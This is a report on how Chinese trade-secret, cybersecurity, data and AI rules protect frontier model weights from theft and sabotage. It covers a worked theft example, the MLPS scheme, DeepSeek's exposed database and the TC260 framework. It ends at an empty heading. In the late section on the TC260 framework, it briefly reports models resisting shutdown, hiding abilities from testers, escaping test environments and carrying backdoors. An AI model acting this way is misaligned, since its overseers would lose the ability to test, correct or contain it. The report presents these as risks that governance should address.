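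A new Supreme People's Court interpretation on punitive damages has applied since 1 May 2026. Jiao, in *China's Revised Punitive-Damages Interpretation for IP Disputes*, explains that it keeps the two requirements of intent and seriousness. The interpretation also makes the infringer's gains easier to estimate. According to the court's announcement, judges can start from operating profit and, if the profit margin is unknown, use the industry average or the owner's margin. A claimant who declines to ask for punitive damages after the court has explained the option can't sue for them later.

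Punitive damages awards are uncommon. CMS's *China Released Interpretation on the Application of Punitive Damages* gives the court's figure of 1,471 cases since 2021 across all types of intellectual property.

Both measures depend on profit, which is a weakness for AI developers. Many AI companies make none, and a thief who uses stolen weights for internal research may have no sales to count. Under a 2020 interpretation on trade-secret cases, a court can use licence fees as a guide to the owner's loss, and can consider development costs if the secret has become public. Otherwise the claimant's award may be capped at 5 million yuan.

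### What a non-compete clause can do

A non-compete clause keeps a former employee away from competitors for a time, so the employer does not have to prove that anyone used a secret. But the Labour Contract Law limits these clauses to senior managers, senior technical staff and others who owe a duty of confidentiality, and to two years after they leave. The employer must pay monthly compensation throughout. If the contract does not set the amount, a former employee who has complied can claim 30% of their average monthly wage, or the local minimum wage if that is higher.

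An interpretation on labour disputes, in force since 1 September 2025, narrowed these clauses further. A clause does not bind someone who never had access to the employer's secrets, and a court will strike out any part that goes beyond the secrets the person knew. These limits make it harder for a company to bind its whole workforce as a precaution.

An employee who breaks a valid non-compete clause has to pay the agreed penalty. A rich competitor may be willing to cover it, but the employer can still insist that the employee stay away until the period ends. AI changes quickly, so much of what an engineer remembers will have lost its value after two years.

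### A worked example: weights that cost 50 million yuan

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese developer can read an unreleased model's weights for his work. In his last week he uploads them to a private cloud drive, then joins a Chinese competitor. In this invented example, training the model cost 50 million yuan, and a reasonable licence fee would be 4 million yuan. The competitor makes 6 million yuan in operating profit from a service built on the weights, and the developer loses 5 million yuan in profit.

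**The administrative route** is the simplest. The developer reports the theft to the market regulator, usually at city level or above for technical secrets, with initial evidence of the secret and specific leads such as the upload log. SAMR can order the competitor to stop using the weights and delete them, and to destroy products that contain the secret, which probably include any model retrained from the stolen one. If it treats the whole 6 million yuan profit as illegal gains, it confiscates that amount and can add a fine of up to 5 million. It can fine the engineer separately. The developer gets no damages through this route. According to China IPR, both Chinese and foreign companies have rarely used it.

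**The civil route** compensates the developer, which would claim the competitor's gain of 6 million yuan because that is larger than its own loss of 5 million. If the court finds the theft intentional and serious, it can award up to five times that figure, or 30 million yuan, which is still well below the cost of training. If the two companies' accounts are too poor to establish either the gain or the loss, the award can't exceed 5 million yuan plus expenses. The engineer is also liable but probably can't pay millions.

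**The criminal route** depends on what happened to the file:

| What happened to the weights | Measure of loss | Loss in the example | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police found them before anyone used them | Licence fee | 4 million yuan | 3 to 10 years |
| The competitor used them | Lost profit, or the licence fee if higher | 5 million yuan | 3 to 10 years |
| Someone posted them online for anyone to download | Commercial value, including development cost | Possibly 50 million yuan or more | 3 to 10 years |

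The engineer faces at least three years in prison even if nobody ran the model, because a licence fee of 4 million yuan is above the 3 million threshold. The interpretation allows a lighter sentence where the secret was never used or disclosed, but in Chinese law that normally means a lower sentence within the range, not one below it. If the licence fee were 2 million yuan, the maximum for an unused copy would be three years. The sentence therefore depends heavily on the licence fee assigned to a model that the developer may never have licensed.

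He also faces a fine, generally one to ten times his illegal gains, so 1 to 10 million yuan if the competitor paid him 1 million for the file. The competitor's managers can go to prison too, but only if they knew of the theft. In a civil case, it is enough that they should have known. A cloud company that knowingly stored the stolen file could be an accomplice.

The developer can combine all three routes. China IPR's review of the 2025 rulings found that the Supreme People's Court treats civil cases as independent of criminal ones, so a developer may not have to wait for a criminal verdict before suing. If the competitor cannot pay both the damages and the fines, the developer's damages come first.

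### If the weights go abroad

Since March 2021, Article 219-1 has made it a separate offence to steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide trade secrets for an institution, organisation or person outside China. The basic offence has no loss threshold. A loss of 300,000 yuan, which would be just enough to make a domestic theft criminal, carries a minimum sentence of five years under Article 219-1.

| Loss or gain | Recipient in China | Recipient outside China |
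|---|---|---|
| Below 300,000 yuan | Usually no crime | Up to 5 years |
| 300,000 to 3 million yuan | Up to 3 years | 5 years or more |
| 3 million yuan or more | 3 to 10 years | 5 years or more |

In Chinese law a fixed term for a single offence can run to 15 years, so the engineer's sentencing range would rise from 3–10 years to 5–15 years. Article 219-1 applies even when the recipient is an ordinary foreign company. National Law Review contrasts this with the US Economic Espionage Act, which requires a link to a foreign state. An engineer who takes weights to a start-up in Singapore would therefore face the same charge as one who sells them to an intelligence service. Before the article became law, China IPR's *Treating the “Foreign” Differently in Trade Secret Enforcement* (2020) criticised it for treating cases differently according to whether a foreign party was involved.

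A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary is a Chinese legal person, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the secret was meant for the parent company or someone else abroad. If the file also counted as a state secret, laws with heavier penalties would apply.

The other two routes are weaker against acts committed abroad. Article 40 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, new in 2025, extends the law to acts abroad that disrupt the Chinese market and harm Chinese businesses, and the SAMR provisions repeat this for trade secrets. (National Law Review's translation of the provisions omits the words "outside the territory", so readers can't tell that the clause covers acts abroad.) But SAMR cannot search an office in California, and a Chinese judgment has little effect on a company with no assets in China unless a foreign court agrees to enforce it.

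### What the law does not reach

The SAMR provisions expressly allow former employees to use the general knowledge, skills and experience they gained at work. This does not extend to specific secrets, whether kept in a file or remembered. An engineer who tells his new team his old employer's unpublished data mix from memory breaks the law just as if he had emailed it.

Secrets that a departing employee carries in his memory leave almost no evidence. The most valuable thing he knows may be that three expensive approaches failed. If his new employer never tries them, its model won't show why. The provisions count adjusting one's business on the basis of a secret as using it, but the developer would first have to learn that this had happened. A rival may also lawfully reach the same result through its own research.

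Staff may also disclose secrets to state bodies, as the law allows, to expose illegal conduct or protect national security or the public interest. The exception does not list disclosure to journalists or the public.

Trade-secret law mostly doesn't cover distillation either. A chatbot's answers to paying customers are hard to call secret, and reverse engineering a product bought on the open market is generally lawful. Article 13, on data, may fit better if the copier used fake accounts or got around technical blocks. But it is unsettled whether a model's answers count as data that its developer lawfully "holds". National Law Review's *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) noted that the revision gives no guidance on distillation.

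Trade-secret law also does not cover sabotage, unless the saboteur takes something. It covers obtaining, disclosing and using a secret, so an insider who corrupts the only copy of a model's weights has not infringed a trade secret, even though the company has permanently lost the weights.

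## What security duties do China's cyber and data laws place on an AI developer?

Trade-secret law helps a developer that has already chosen to protect its weights, but China's cyber and data laws require every company that runs a network to secure it. Regulators can punish carelessness even if nobody stole anything.

The Cybersecurity Law covers networks, and the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers data. Mark's *China Releases Regulations on Network Data Security Management* (2024) describes the State Council's 2025 Network Data Security Regulations as detailed guidance on these two laws and the Personal Information Protection Law.

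### The Cybersecurity Law after its 2026 amendment

CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) is an English translation of the amended law by a research centre at Georgetown University. The law defines a "network" very broadly, as any system of computers that collects, stores or processes information according to rules, and "network data" as any electronic data that passes through one. A GPU cluster in a locked building is therefore a network, the developer is its operator, and the weights are network data, even if the public never uses the model.

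Under Article 23, an operator must put someone in charge of cybersecurity, defend against intrusions, log network activity, and use measures such as encryption and backups. It must keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for a sabotage case. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance say the interference began in March 2024. A company that kept logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted that month's logs by the time the story became public in October.

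The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and has 14 articles, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The change that drew the most attention is the new Article 20 on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Article 20 places no duty on companies, so a developer can't really breach it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) describes it mainly as a legal basis for later AI rules.

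The higher fines matter more. These are the fines for an ordinary operator that neglects its security duties:

| Result of the failure | Company fine before 2026 | Company fine now | Fine on responsible staff now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | None, only a warning | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, optional | None |
| Harm to cybersecurity, or refusal to fix the problem | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
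| Severe, such as a large data leak | No separate tier | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally severe | No separate tier | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

The law doesn't define a large data leak. A stolen weights file may run to terabytes but contain no personal data, so a regulator could argue that the theft does or doesn't qualify. Even the maximum fine, about $1.5 million, is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The personal fines may matter more to managers.

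The law also applies directly to the insider. Article 29 forbids anyone to intrude into another's network, interfere with its normal functioning or steal its data. If the conduct falls short of a crime, the police can detain the person for up to 15 days and fine them up to 1 million yuan. The police can therefore punish a saboteur whose damage is too small, or too hard to value, for the criminal offences. The offender is also barred from cybersecurity management and key network posts for five years, or for life after a criminal conviction. The ban probably doesn't stop them from working as a researcher elsewhere.

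### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme, step by step

Article 23 requires operators to meet these duties through the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which CSET translates as the "ranked cybersecurity protection system". The police ran the scheme before the Cybersecurity Law existed, and the procedure still follows measures from 2007, *信息安全等级保护管理办法*.

**Grading.** The operator proposes a level for each of its systems. The level depends on who a breach would hurt and how badly:

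| Who or what would suffer | Harm | Serious harm | Exceptionally serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

A developer's own losses count only in the table's top row. If the theft or destruction of a model would hurt only the company, the training cluster can't go above level 2, however much the model cost. To justify level 3, someone has to conclude that the loss would harm national security or seriously harm the public. A popular chatbot is easier to place at level 3, since abuse or an outage could affect millions of people. A developer could therefore protect its chatbot more strictly than the cluster that holds its best unreleased model.

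Training data may need its own MLPS grade. AppInChina's *What is China’s MLPS Filing and Who Needs one?*, a guide from a compliance firm, lists large datasets for training algorithms among the data resources that operators must file.

For systems graded level 2 or above, outside experts review the proposed grade and the operator files it with the police, usually at city level, within 30 days of settling the grade or of putting a new system into operation. The police can send a grade back if they think it is wrong.

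**Testing.** A licensed testing firm then checks the system against national standards. At level 3, both this test and a police inspection must take place at least once a year. The 2007 measures set no testing interval for level 2, so a cluster graded too low also gets much less outside scrutiny.

The police may soon have more detailed inspection rules. The Ministry of Public Security closed its consultation on draft measures on 28 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

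A developer that trains on someone else's cloud still has these duties and must also manage the provider. The 2019 standards add requirements for cloud systems, which Inside Privacy's *China Released Core National Standards Updating Mandatory Cybersecurity Requirements* summarises. For example, a cloud platform may not host a system with a higher level than its own.

#### What level 3 requires

The requirements are in GB/T 22239-2019, and testers check them with a companion standard, GB/T 28448-2019. Both are recommended standards, but the Cybersecurity Law makes the scheme compulsory, so an operator can't treat them as optional. Several of the level 3 requirements bear directly on insiders:

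- Users log in with at least two kinds of proof, and the operator removes shared and outdated accounts.
- Administrators get only the permissions their work needs, and access rules apply to individual files and database tables.
- Logs cover every user's important actions, and the operator protects and backs them up so that nobody can quietly delete or alter them.
- System, audit and security administrators have separate roles, and the security administrator may hold no other post.
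- Staff need approval before they change connections, components or settings, and the record of the change must be unalterable.
- The company checks the identity, background and qualifications of new hires, has them sign confidentiality agreements, and cuts off access promptly when they leave.

Separating administrators is especially useful against theft. An administrator who runs the servers can usually read everything on them, so someone else has to keep the log of what they did. The approval rule is aimed more at sabotage. Tian's former colleagues accuse him of altering a software library shared by a whole cluster, which an intern should not have been able to do alone on a level 3 system. ByteDance's grade for that cluster isn't public.

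Level 2 is weaker than level 3, as it does not require a second login factor, access rules for individual files or encrypted storage of important business data. Even level 3 offers little protection against an engineer who is authorised to read the weights and slowly copies them out. It requires the operator to detect or restrict unauthorised connections to outside networks, but not to limit how much data a server can send, a measure RAND recommends at SL4.

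### Critical infrastructure and background checks

Operators of "critical information infrastructure" must also run security background checks on their head of security and on staff in key positions, back up important systems against disaster, and test their defences every year. They need a government review before buying products that may affect national security. Their maximum fine rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan in 2026, as 方禹 notes in a commentary on the amendment.

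No leading Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have this status. Article 33 names sectors such as telecoms and information services, energy and finance, and also covers any system whose failure or leaks could severely endanger national security or the public interest. It does not mention AI. Under State Council regulations in force since September 2021, the ministry in charge of a sector decides which operators qualify and notifies those operators and the police. There is no public list, so a developer could have the status without outsiders knowing.

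Cloud companies look like stronger candidates. The police document that DigiChina translates as *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020) lists cloud and big-data platforms among the systems to include if they meet the criteria. This could affect Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and also builds models, but the classification would apply to particular systems and might not cover a research cluster.

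It is also unclear which posts count as key. A server administrator almost certainly holds a key post, but a researcher who can read the model weights might not, even though the researcher could do as much damage.

### The Data Security Law and important data

The Data Security Law covers any electronic or other record of information, so weights fall under it too. Every organisation that handles data must have a security system, train its staff, watch for risks and respond to incidents. If it fails, fines run up to 500,000 yuan, or 2 million after a large leak. (The law also restricts handing data to foreign courts and police.)

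The 2025 Regulations make the general duty more specific (English text in Sabio, 2025, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*). Article 9 requires encryption, backups, access control and authentication for network data. Article 19 also requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data, a duty that AI-specific rules develop further.

The strictest duties apply to important data, the legal class of data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public. A company that handles it must:

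- set up a data security body under a named officer, who belongs to the management team and may report directly to the regulator
- assess the risk before giving the data to another company
- assess its own handling of the data every year and report the result

Companies with important data of a type and scale that regulators specify must also run background checks on that officer and on key staff. They can ask the police and the state security authorities to help.

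Separate rules for the yearly assessment took effect on 20 August 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* explains that companies must report within 20 working days of finishing the assessment. The assessment identifies risks, whereas MLPS testing checks a system against a fixed list. It covers one form of sabotage, data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. It also covers models that memorise their training data and reveal it.

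By default, a frontier model's weights are ordinary data rather than important data. Companies must identify and declare their important data, and regulators then confirm it or publish catalogues. No published catalogue is known to list model weights. They arguably qualify under a recommended standard on classifying data, GB/T 43697-2024, which counts data that bears on China's scientific strength or international competitiveness. But under Article 37 of the Regulations, data that no regulator has designated as important doesn't need the security review for exporting important data.

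A developer can also take on some of the same duties because of how many users it has. Under Article 28, a company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, as a successful chatbot easily does, must also appoint the data security officer and security body. The officer is responsible for data security across the company, so the appointment should help protect the model weights even though user data triggered it.

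### How quickly a developer must report an incident

The CAC's incident reporting measures, translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, took effect on 1 November 2025. Critical infrastructure operators must report a serious incident within one hour, and central government bodies within two. Other companies, probably including most AI developers, have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. If a company doesn't yet know the cause, it can report the basic facts first and add the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of resolving the incident.

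The reporting duty covers only incidents above a certain severity. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than 1 million people's personal information. Direct economic losses also qualify under the grading guidelines, starting at 5 million yuan.

Sabotage can count as an incident, as hacking can. The CAC's Q&A on the measures includes events with human causes in its definition if they harm a network, its data or the services that run on it and negatively affect the country, society or the economy. If ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim reflected direct losses, a similar case today could cross the threshold, though it is debatable whether one company's ruined training run harms "the economy".

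Since January 2025, a company that finds signs of a crime while handling a data security incident must also report them to the police or the state security authorities. In 2024, ByteDance reported its intern to the intern's university and two industry alliances. Today, a developer that discovered altered data or stolen files would have much less freedom to handle the matter privately.

### DeepSeek's open database

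In January 2025, the security firm Wiz looked at DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's programming interface, directory structures and details of its internal services. A visitor could run any command on the database. Depending on how DeepSeek had set it up, they might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the same server, but Wiz did not try. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which quickly closed off access. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, and Fortune (2025) reported them two days later.

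The exposure engaged several duties that were already in force:

| Duty | How the database bears on it |
|---|---|
| Protect the network from unauthorised access (Cybersecurity Law, now Article 23) | Anyone on the internet could get in and take full control |
| Use access control and authentication (Regulations, Article 9) | There was no login at all |
| Fix a leak of personal information, inform users and report it (Cybersecurity Law, now Article 44) | DeepSeek fixed the problem, but is not known to have informed users or regulators |

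The earliest of these logs dates from less than a week after the Regulations took effect. DeepSeek's MLPS level isn't public, but a tester should have caught the problem at any level that requires a test. A testing association's 2019 guideline, *网络安全等级保护测评高风险判定指引*, treats access to system functions without a login as high risk, and a system with an unresolved high risk can't pass. The four-hour reporting deadline did not yet exist, and it might not have applied anyway, because a million log entries could come from far fewer than a million people.

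No Chinese penalty over the exposure has become public. That is weak evidence that regulators imposed none, since they can summon a company's managers for a private interview or waive a fine for a minor first offence that the company fixes quickly. At the time, the Cybersecurity Law let regulators fine a company at most 100,000 yuan for neglecting network security, but up to 1 million yuan, or ten times any illegal gains, for failing to protect personal information. For a comparable exposure today, the network security fine alone could reach 2 million yuan if regulators classed it as a large data leak.

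Chinese researchers would have had to be more careful about publishing such a discovery. Article 28 requires anyone who publicises vulnerabilities or intrusions to follow national rules, and the fine for a violation can now reach 1 million yuan. The public record of security failures at Chinese AI companies may be thinner as a result.

Wiz did not report finding any model weights. DeepSeek's leading models were already open, but exposure of an unreleased model on the same server would have been more serious.

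### Does any duty protect the weights file itself?

Most of these duties protect weights only through the system that stores them. The system's MLPS grade determines the requirements for access rules, logs and separate administrators. If a developer copies its weights from a level 3 cluster to a level 2 one, the requirements drop, even though the weights are just as valuable. If an engineer takes a copy home on a laptop, those requirements don't apply because the laptop has no grade.

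Level 3 requires encryption for "important business data", which is the closest it comes to protecting the weights file itself. A developer can reasonably put its weights in that category, and a tester can ask why if it hasn't. The term differs from "important data" in the Data Security Law, and the requirement applies only inside a system already graded Level 3.

Article 9 of the Regulations applies to data wherever a company keeps it, so it covers model weights as well as trivial data. The law calls for stronger protection for data whose loss would do more harm, but it leaves the developer to judge how much protection a model needs.

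The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, far above the maximum for neglecting network security. If a model has memorised details about real people, a leak of its weights might count as a leak of personal information, and the developer could then face these larger fines.

If model weights were classified as important data, the developer would have to assess the risk before sharing them, write security duties into its contracts with recipients, and include every system that held a copy in its yearly assessment. Open releases would also become very difficult, because publishing a file online makes it available abroad, and important data needs a CAC security assessment before it leaves China. Because the government wants Chinese open-weight models to spread, it has a good reason to keep weights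 out of the catalogues, or at least to list only the weights of models that developers intend to keep closed.

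## Do China's AI rules and standards require developers to protect model weights?

No binding Chinese AI rule requires developers to protect their model weights. The AI-specific rules cover what services show the public and mostly exclude unreleased models. Any duty to secure weights comes from general cybersecurity and data laws, which apply to the systems where the weights are stored. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, lists weight theft as a risk, but in a framework that is not legally binding.

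### What the Interim Measures cover

CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China, but not to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. They therefore do not cover an unreleased model, however capable, or the cluster that trained it. It is less clear whether posting weights for download counts as a service, but the leading open-weight developers also run chatbots, which certainly count as services.

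The agencies drew this line on purpose. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that, unlike the draft, the final text required companies to keep output within China's information controls only if the public could see it. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told the newspaper that officials have to consider whether enforcement could hurt business. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the Measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

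Most of the security duties in the Measures concern content and users. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, protect what users type in, keep the service stable, and remove and report illegal output. Article 4 also requires them to keep trade secrets. This duty appears alongside respect for intellectual property and business ethics, so it reads as a ban on exposing other people's secrets, not as a requirement that providers protect their own.

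None of the 24 articles mentions model weights or restricts which employees can access a model. The only provision on access to a developer's internal workings is Article 19, which requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to government inspectors and give them technical support. The inspectors must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

The penalties follow the same pattern. Article 21 mostly refers to other laws. Where those don't cover a violation, it allows warnings, orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. Suspension is a threat to a company with a popular chatbot, but it would not affect a model that has no users yet.

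### What registration and GB/T 45654-2025 test

Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes any general-purpose chatbot. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The company tests its training data, its model and its safeguards, and writes a self-assessment.
2. It files this with the provincial cyberspace office, along with its labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
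3. The office tests the model itself and passes the file to CAC.
4. If CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on a model that CAC has already approved goes through a lighter local procedure.

The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 gives the company and the regulator a common benchmark for the first and third steps. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 risk categories in the standard, which cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when a tester draws 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. If more than 5% of a data source is illegal or harmful content, the company should not train on that source.

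A few clauses concern the security of the model itself, and most of them originated in a technical document that TC260 published in 2024. Under these clauses, a provider should keep its training environment separate from the one that answers users, to prevent leaks and improper access. It should also audit its development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities, back up its models and data, and assign data labelling and data review to different people.

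Separating the two environments makes it harder for someone who breaks into a chatbot to reach the training cluster, and a backup would help a developer recover if a saboteur corrupted a model. Splitting up labellers' work makes it harder for one of them to poison the data. But the standard sets no specific requirement for weights and does not limit which researchers may read or copy them.

Registration is also poorly timed for protecting weights. A company registers a model just before launching it, and an open model's weights no longer need protection after launch.

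TC260 also published a practice guide on emergency response in September 2025, which has less standing than a national standard. It sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and Zhang and colleagues note that model tampering and back doors are among the incidents it covers. So a provider that follows the guide will have a plan for a sabotaged model. The guide is for companies running a service, though, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says it doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. (Concordia AI is a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and publishes a regular briefing on it.)

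According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), a TC260 working group met in Shanghai in May to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI. TC260 could easily add a standard on securing weights if regulators wanted one, because the committee, the participants and a list of the risks are already in place.

### Theft of weights in the TC260 framework

That list of risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research bodies and companies under CAC's guidance.

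TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that attackers could exploit flaws or back doors in chips, scheduling software or computing networks to alter a model, steal its weights, hijack a training job or interrupt a computation. The 2024 version already warned that someone could steal or modify a model's parameters, but its warnings about computing infrastructure were mainly that attackers could waste computing resources or use the infrastructure to spread an attack. Version 2.0 (September 2025) kept the earlier structure and mainly added finer risk categories and principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a European standards expert based in China.

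The 3.0 sentence is about flawed equipment. An engineer with a valid login doesn't need a flaw, so the sentence leaves out the insider.

Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework warns that attackers may alter weights directly, plant back doors in them or corrupt them by poisoning the training data. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists a partial remedy among Version 2.0's more than 30 measures: version rollback during research and development. Rollback lets a developer return to an earlier copy, but it only works if the developer knows when the tampering began.

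Testing for this kind of sabotage is weak by the government's own account, and a company could pass every current assessment with a back door in its model. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told CCTV News in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and for back doors in open-source components.

Zhang and colleagues note that the framework had acknowledged before 2026 that people could misuse open-source models. Version 3.0 is more specific about the risk. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't push a fix to every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that one company designs in private. In 华侨网's longer text of a CCTV interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that 3.0 also sets out forbidden conduct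 in downloading and using open models. That puts at least part of the responsibility on the people who use the weights.

Official policy still favours open release. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers justify it partly on security grounds, because defenders can inspect and adapt the models. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Export rules may also affect whether developers must protect model weights.

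**Loss of control.** Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. Version 3.0 keeps the principle and describes what loss of control would look like, citing reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. The preface warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. A model that can obtain permissions nobody gave it is a security problem much like a dishonest employee, and a developer would need some of the same defences against both, such as tight access limits and logs that nobody can alter.

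None of this is binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025), from a US think tank, described version 2.0 as "not a binding regulatory document" but said it might preview later standards and regulations. It also traced the version's origins to CAC. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said much the same about 3.0's legal status in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. English readers can easily miss that 3.0 is a committee's guidance. For example, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) introduced it as something "the Chinese government issued", which makes it sound like a regulation.

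### Where the AI law stands

A general AI law could make some of this binding, but China does not have one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer line about legislation for the healthy development of AI. No official draft is known. The drafts in circulation come from scholars, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) was still reporting new expert drafts in October 2026.

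The best-known of these is by a group that includes Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, an early version that CSET translated into English, covers liability for misuse, the use of copyrighted works in training, and ownership of AI-assisted content. A 2025 update added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Whistleblower protection matters for rules about insiders because a company could otherwise treat an employee who reports a dangerous model as a leaker.

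Zhang Linghan denies that China's AI law has stalled. In essays summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argues that AI needs changes across many existing laws more than it needs one new statute, and that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints. China has since added AI to its Cybersecurity Law through the 2026 amendment, which fits her description. If China continues this way, a duty to protect weights is more likely to appear in a data or cybersecurity rule than in an AI law.

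### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the state-backed AI Industry Alliance organised. Zhang and colleagues quote pledges to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up a way to manage security vulnerabilities. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. Thirteen companies also signed separate commitments on AI agents (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

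Fixing vulnerabilities helps protect weights, but most of these pledges are about what a model does once people can use it. The clearest Chinese promise on weights came in May 2024, when Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The commitments ask companies to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. Signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would handle severe risks.

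Z.ai does not seem to have published a security policy by late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a US nonprofit's comparison of eight AI companies, lists a published framework for each of the five Western firms and none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. A company can have good security without publishing a policy, but outsiders then have no stated commitments to hold it to. The companion table, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), compares the frameworks with a European code that calls for companies to state which attackers their security should stop, the same basis RAND uses for its scale.

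In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI published a Chinese template for such a policy, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, for other developers to adopt. Under the framework, a developer first predicts what a planned model will be able to do, then tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and escaping human control. A model that approaches a "yellow line", or early warning, needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line", which marks unacceptable risk, can stop further development or release.

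Unlike registration, the proposal covers unreleased models, because the developer is supposed to begin before training. The Interim Measures would not cover a dangerous model that stayed inside the company. However, this is only a proposal, and Concordia AI has an interest in it as co-author, which is relevant when its briefings assess the industry.

Companies have done more on safety in 2026, at least in public. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance set up a new safety department in October, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, and Moonshot limited the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Zhang and colleagues say DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

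ByteDance's department is hard to interpret from outside because *anquan* means both safety and security, and a team that tests how a model behaves may have no say over who can log in to the training cluster. Staged releases affect weight security more directly, because a company that holds back the weights while it studies the risks has to protect them for longer.

### How strong is the protection?

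With no published security levels to go on, the available evidence consists of a few incidents and promises:

| Evidence | Date | What it suggests on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek left a database open without a password | January 2025 | That system fell short of SL1, which includes secure logins |
| Former colleagues say a ByteDance intern altered a library shared by a whole cluster | 2024 | If true, the cluster lacked the insider controls of SL3 |
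| Seventeen companies promised to manage vulnerabilities | December 2024 | Basic practice at SL1 and SL2, if they do it |
| Z.ai promised insider-threat safeguards for weights | May 2024 | An SL3 aim, with no published detail |

The two incidents are stronger evidence than the promises, and they suggest that parts of two leading companies were below SL3 in 2024 and early 2025. They are weak evidence about either company as a whole. The ByteDance allegations are disputed, and the company has had two years to fix its cluster.

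There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has reached RAND's SL4 or SL5. Outside estimates place few if any leading developers that high, so this doesn't put Chinese developers far behind. A Chinese company that meets every requirement of level 3 in the Multi-Level Protection Scheme would have several of RAND's SL2 and SL3 measures. It is unknown whether any lab has put its research cluster at level 3 of the scheme.

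### Is safety just compliance?

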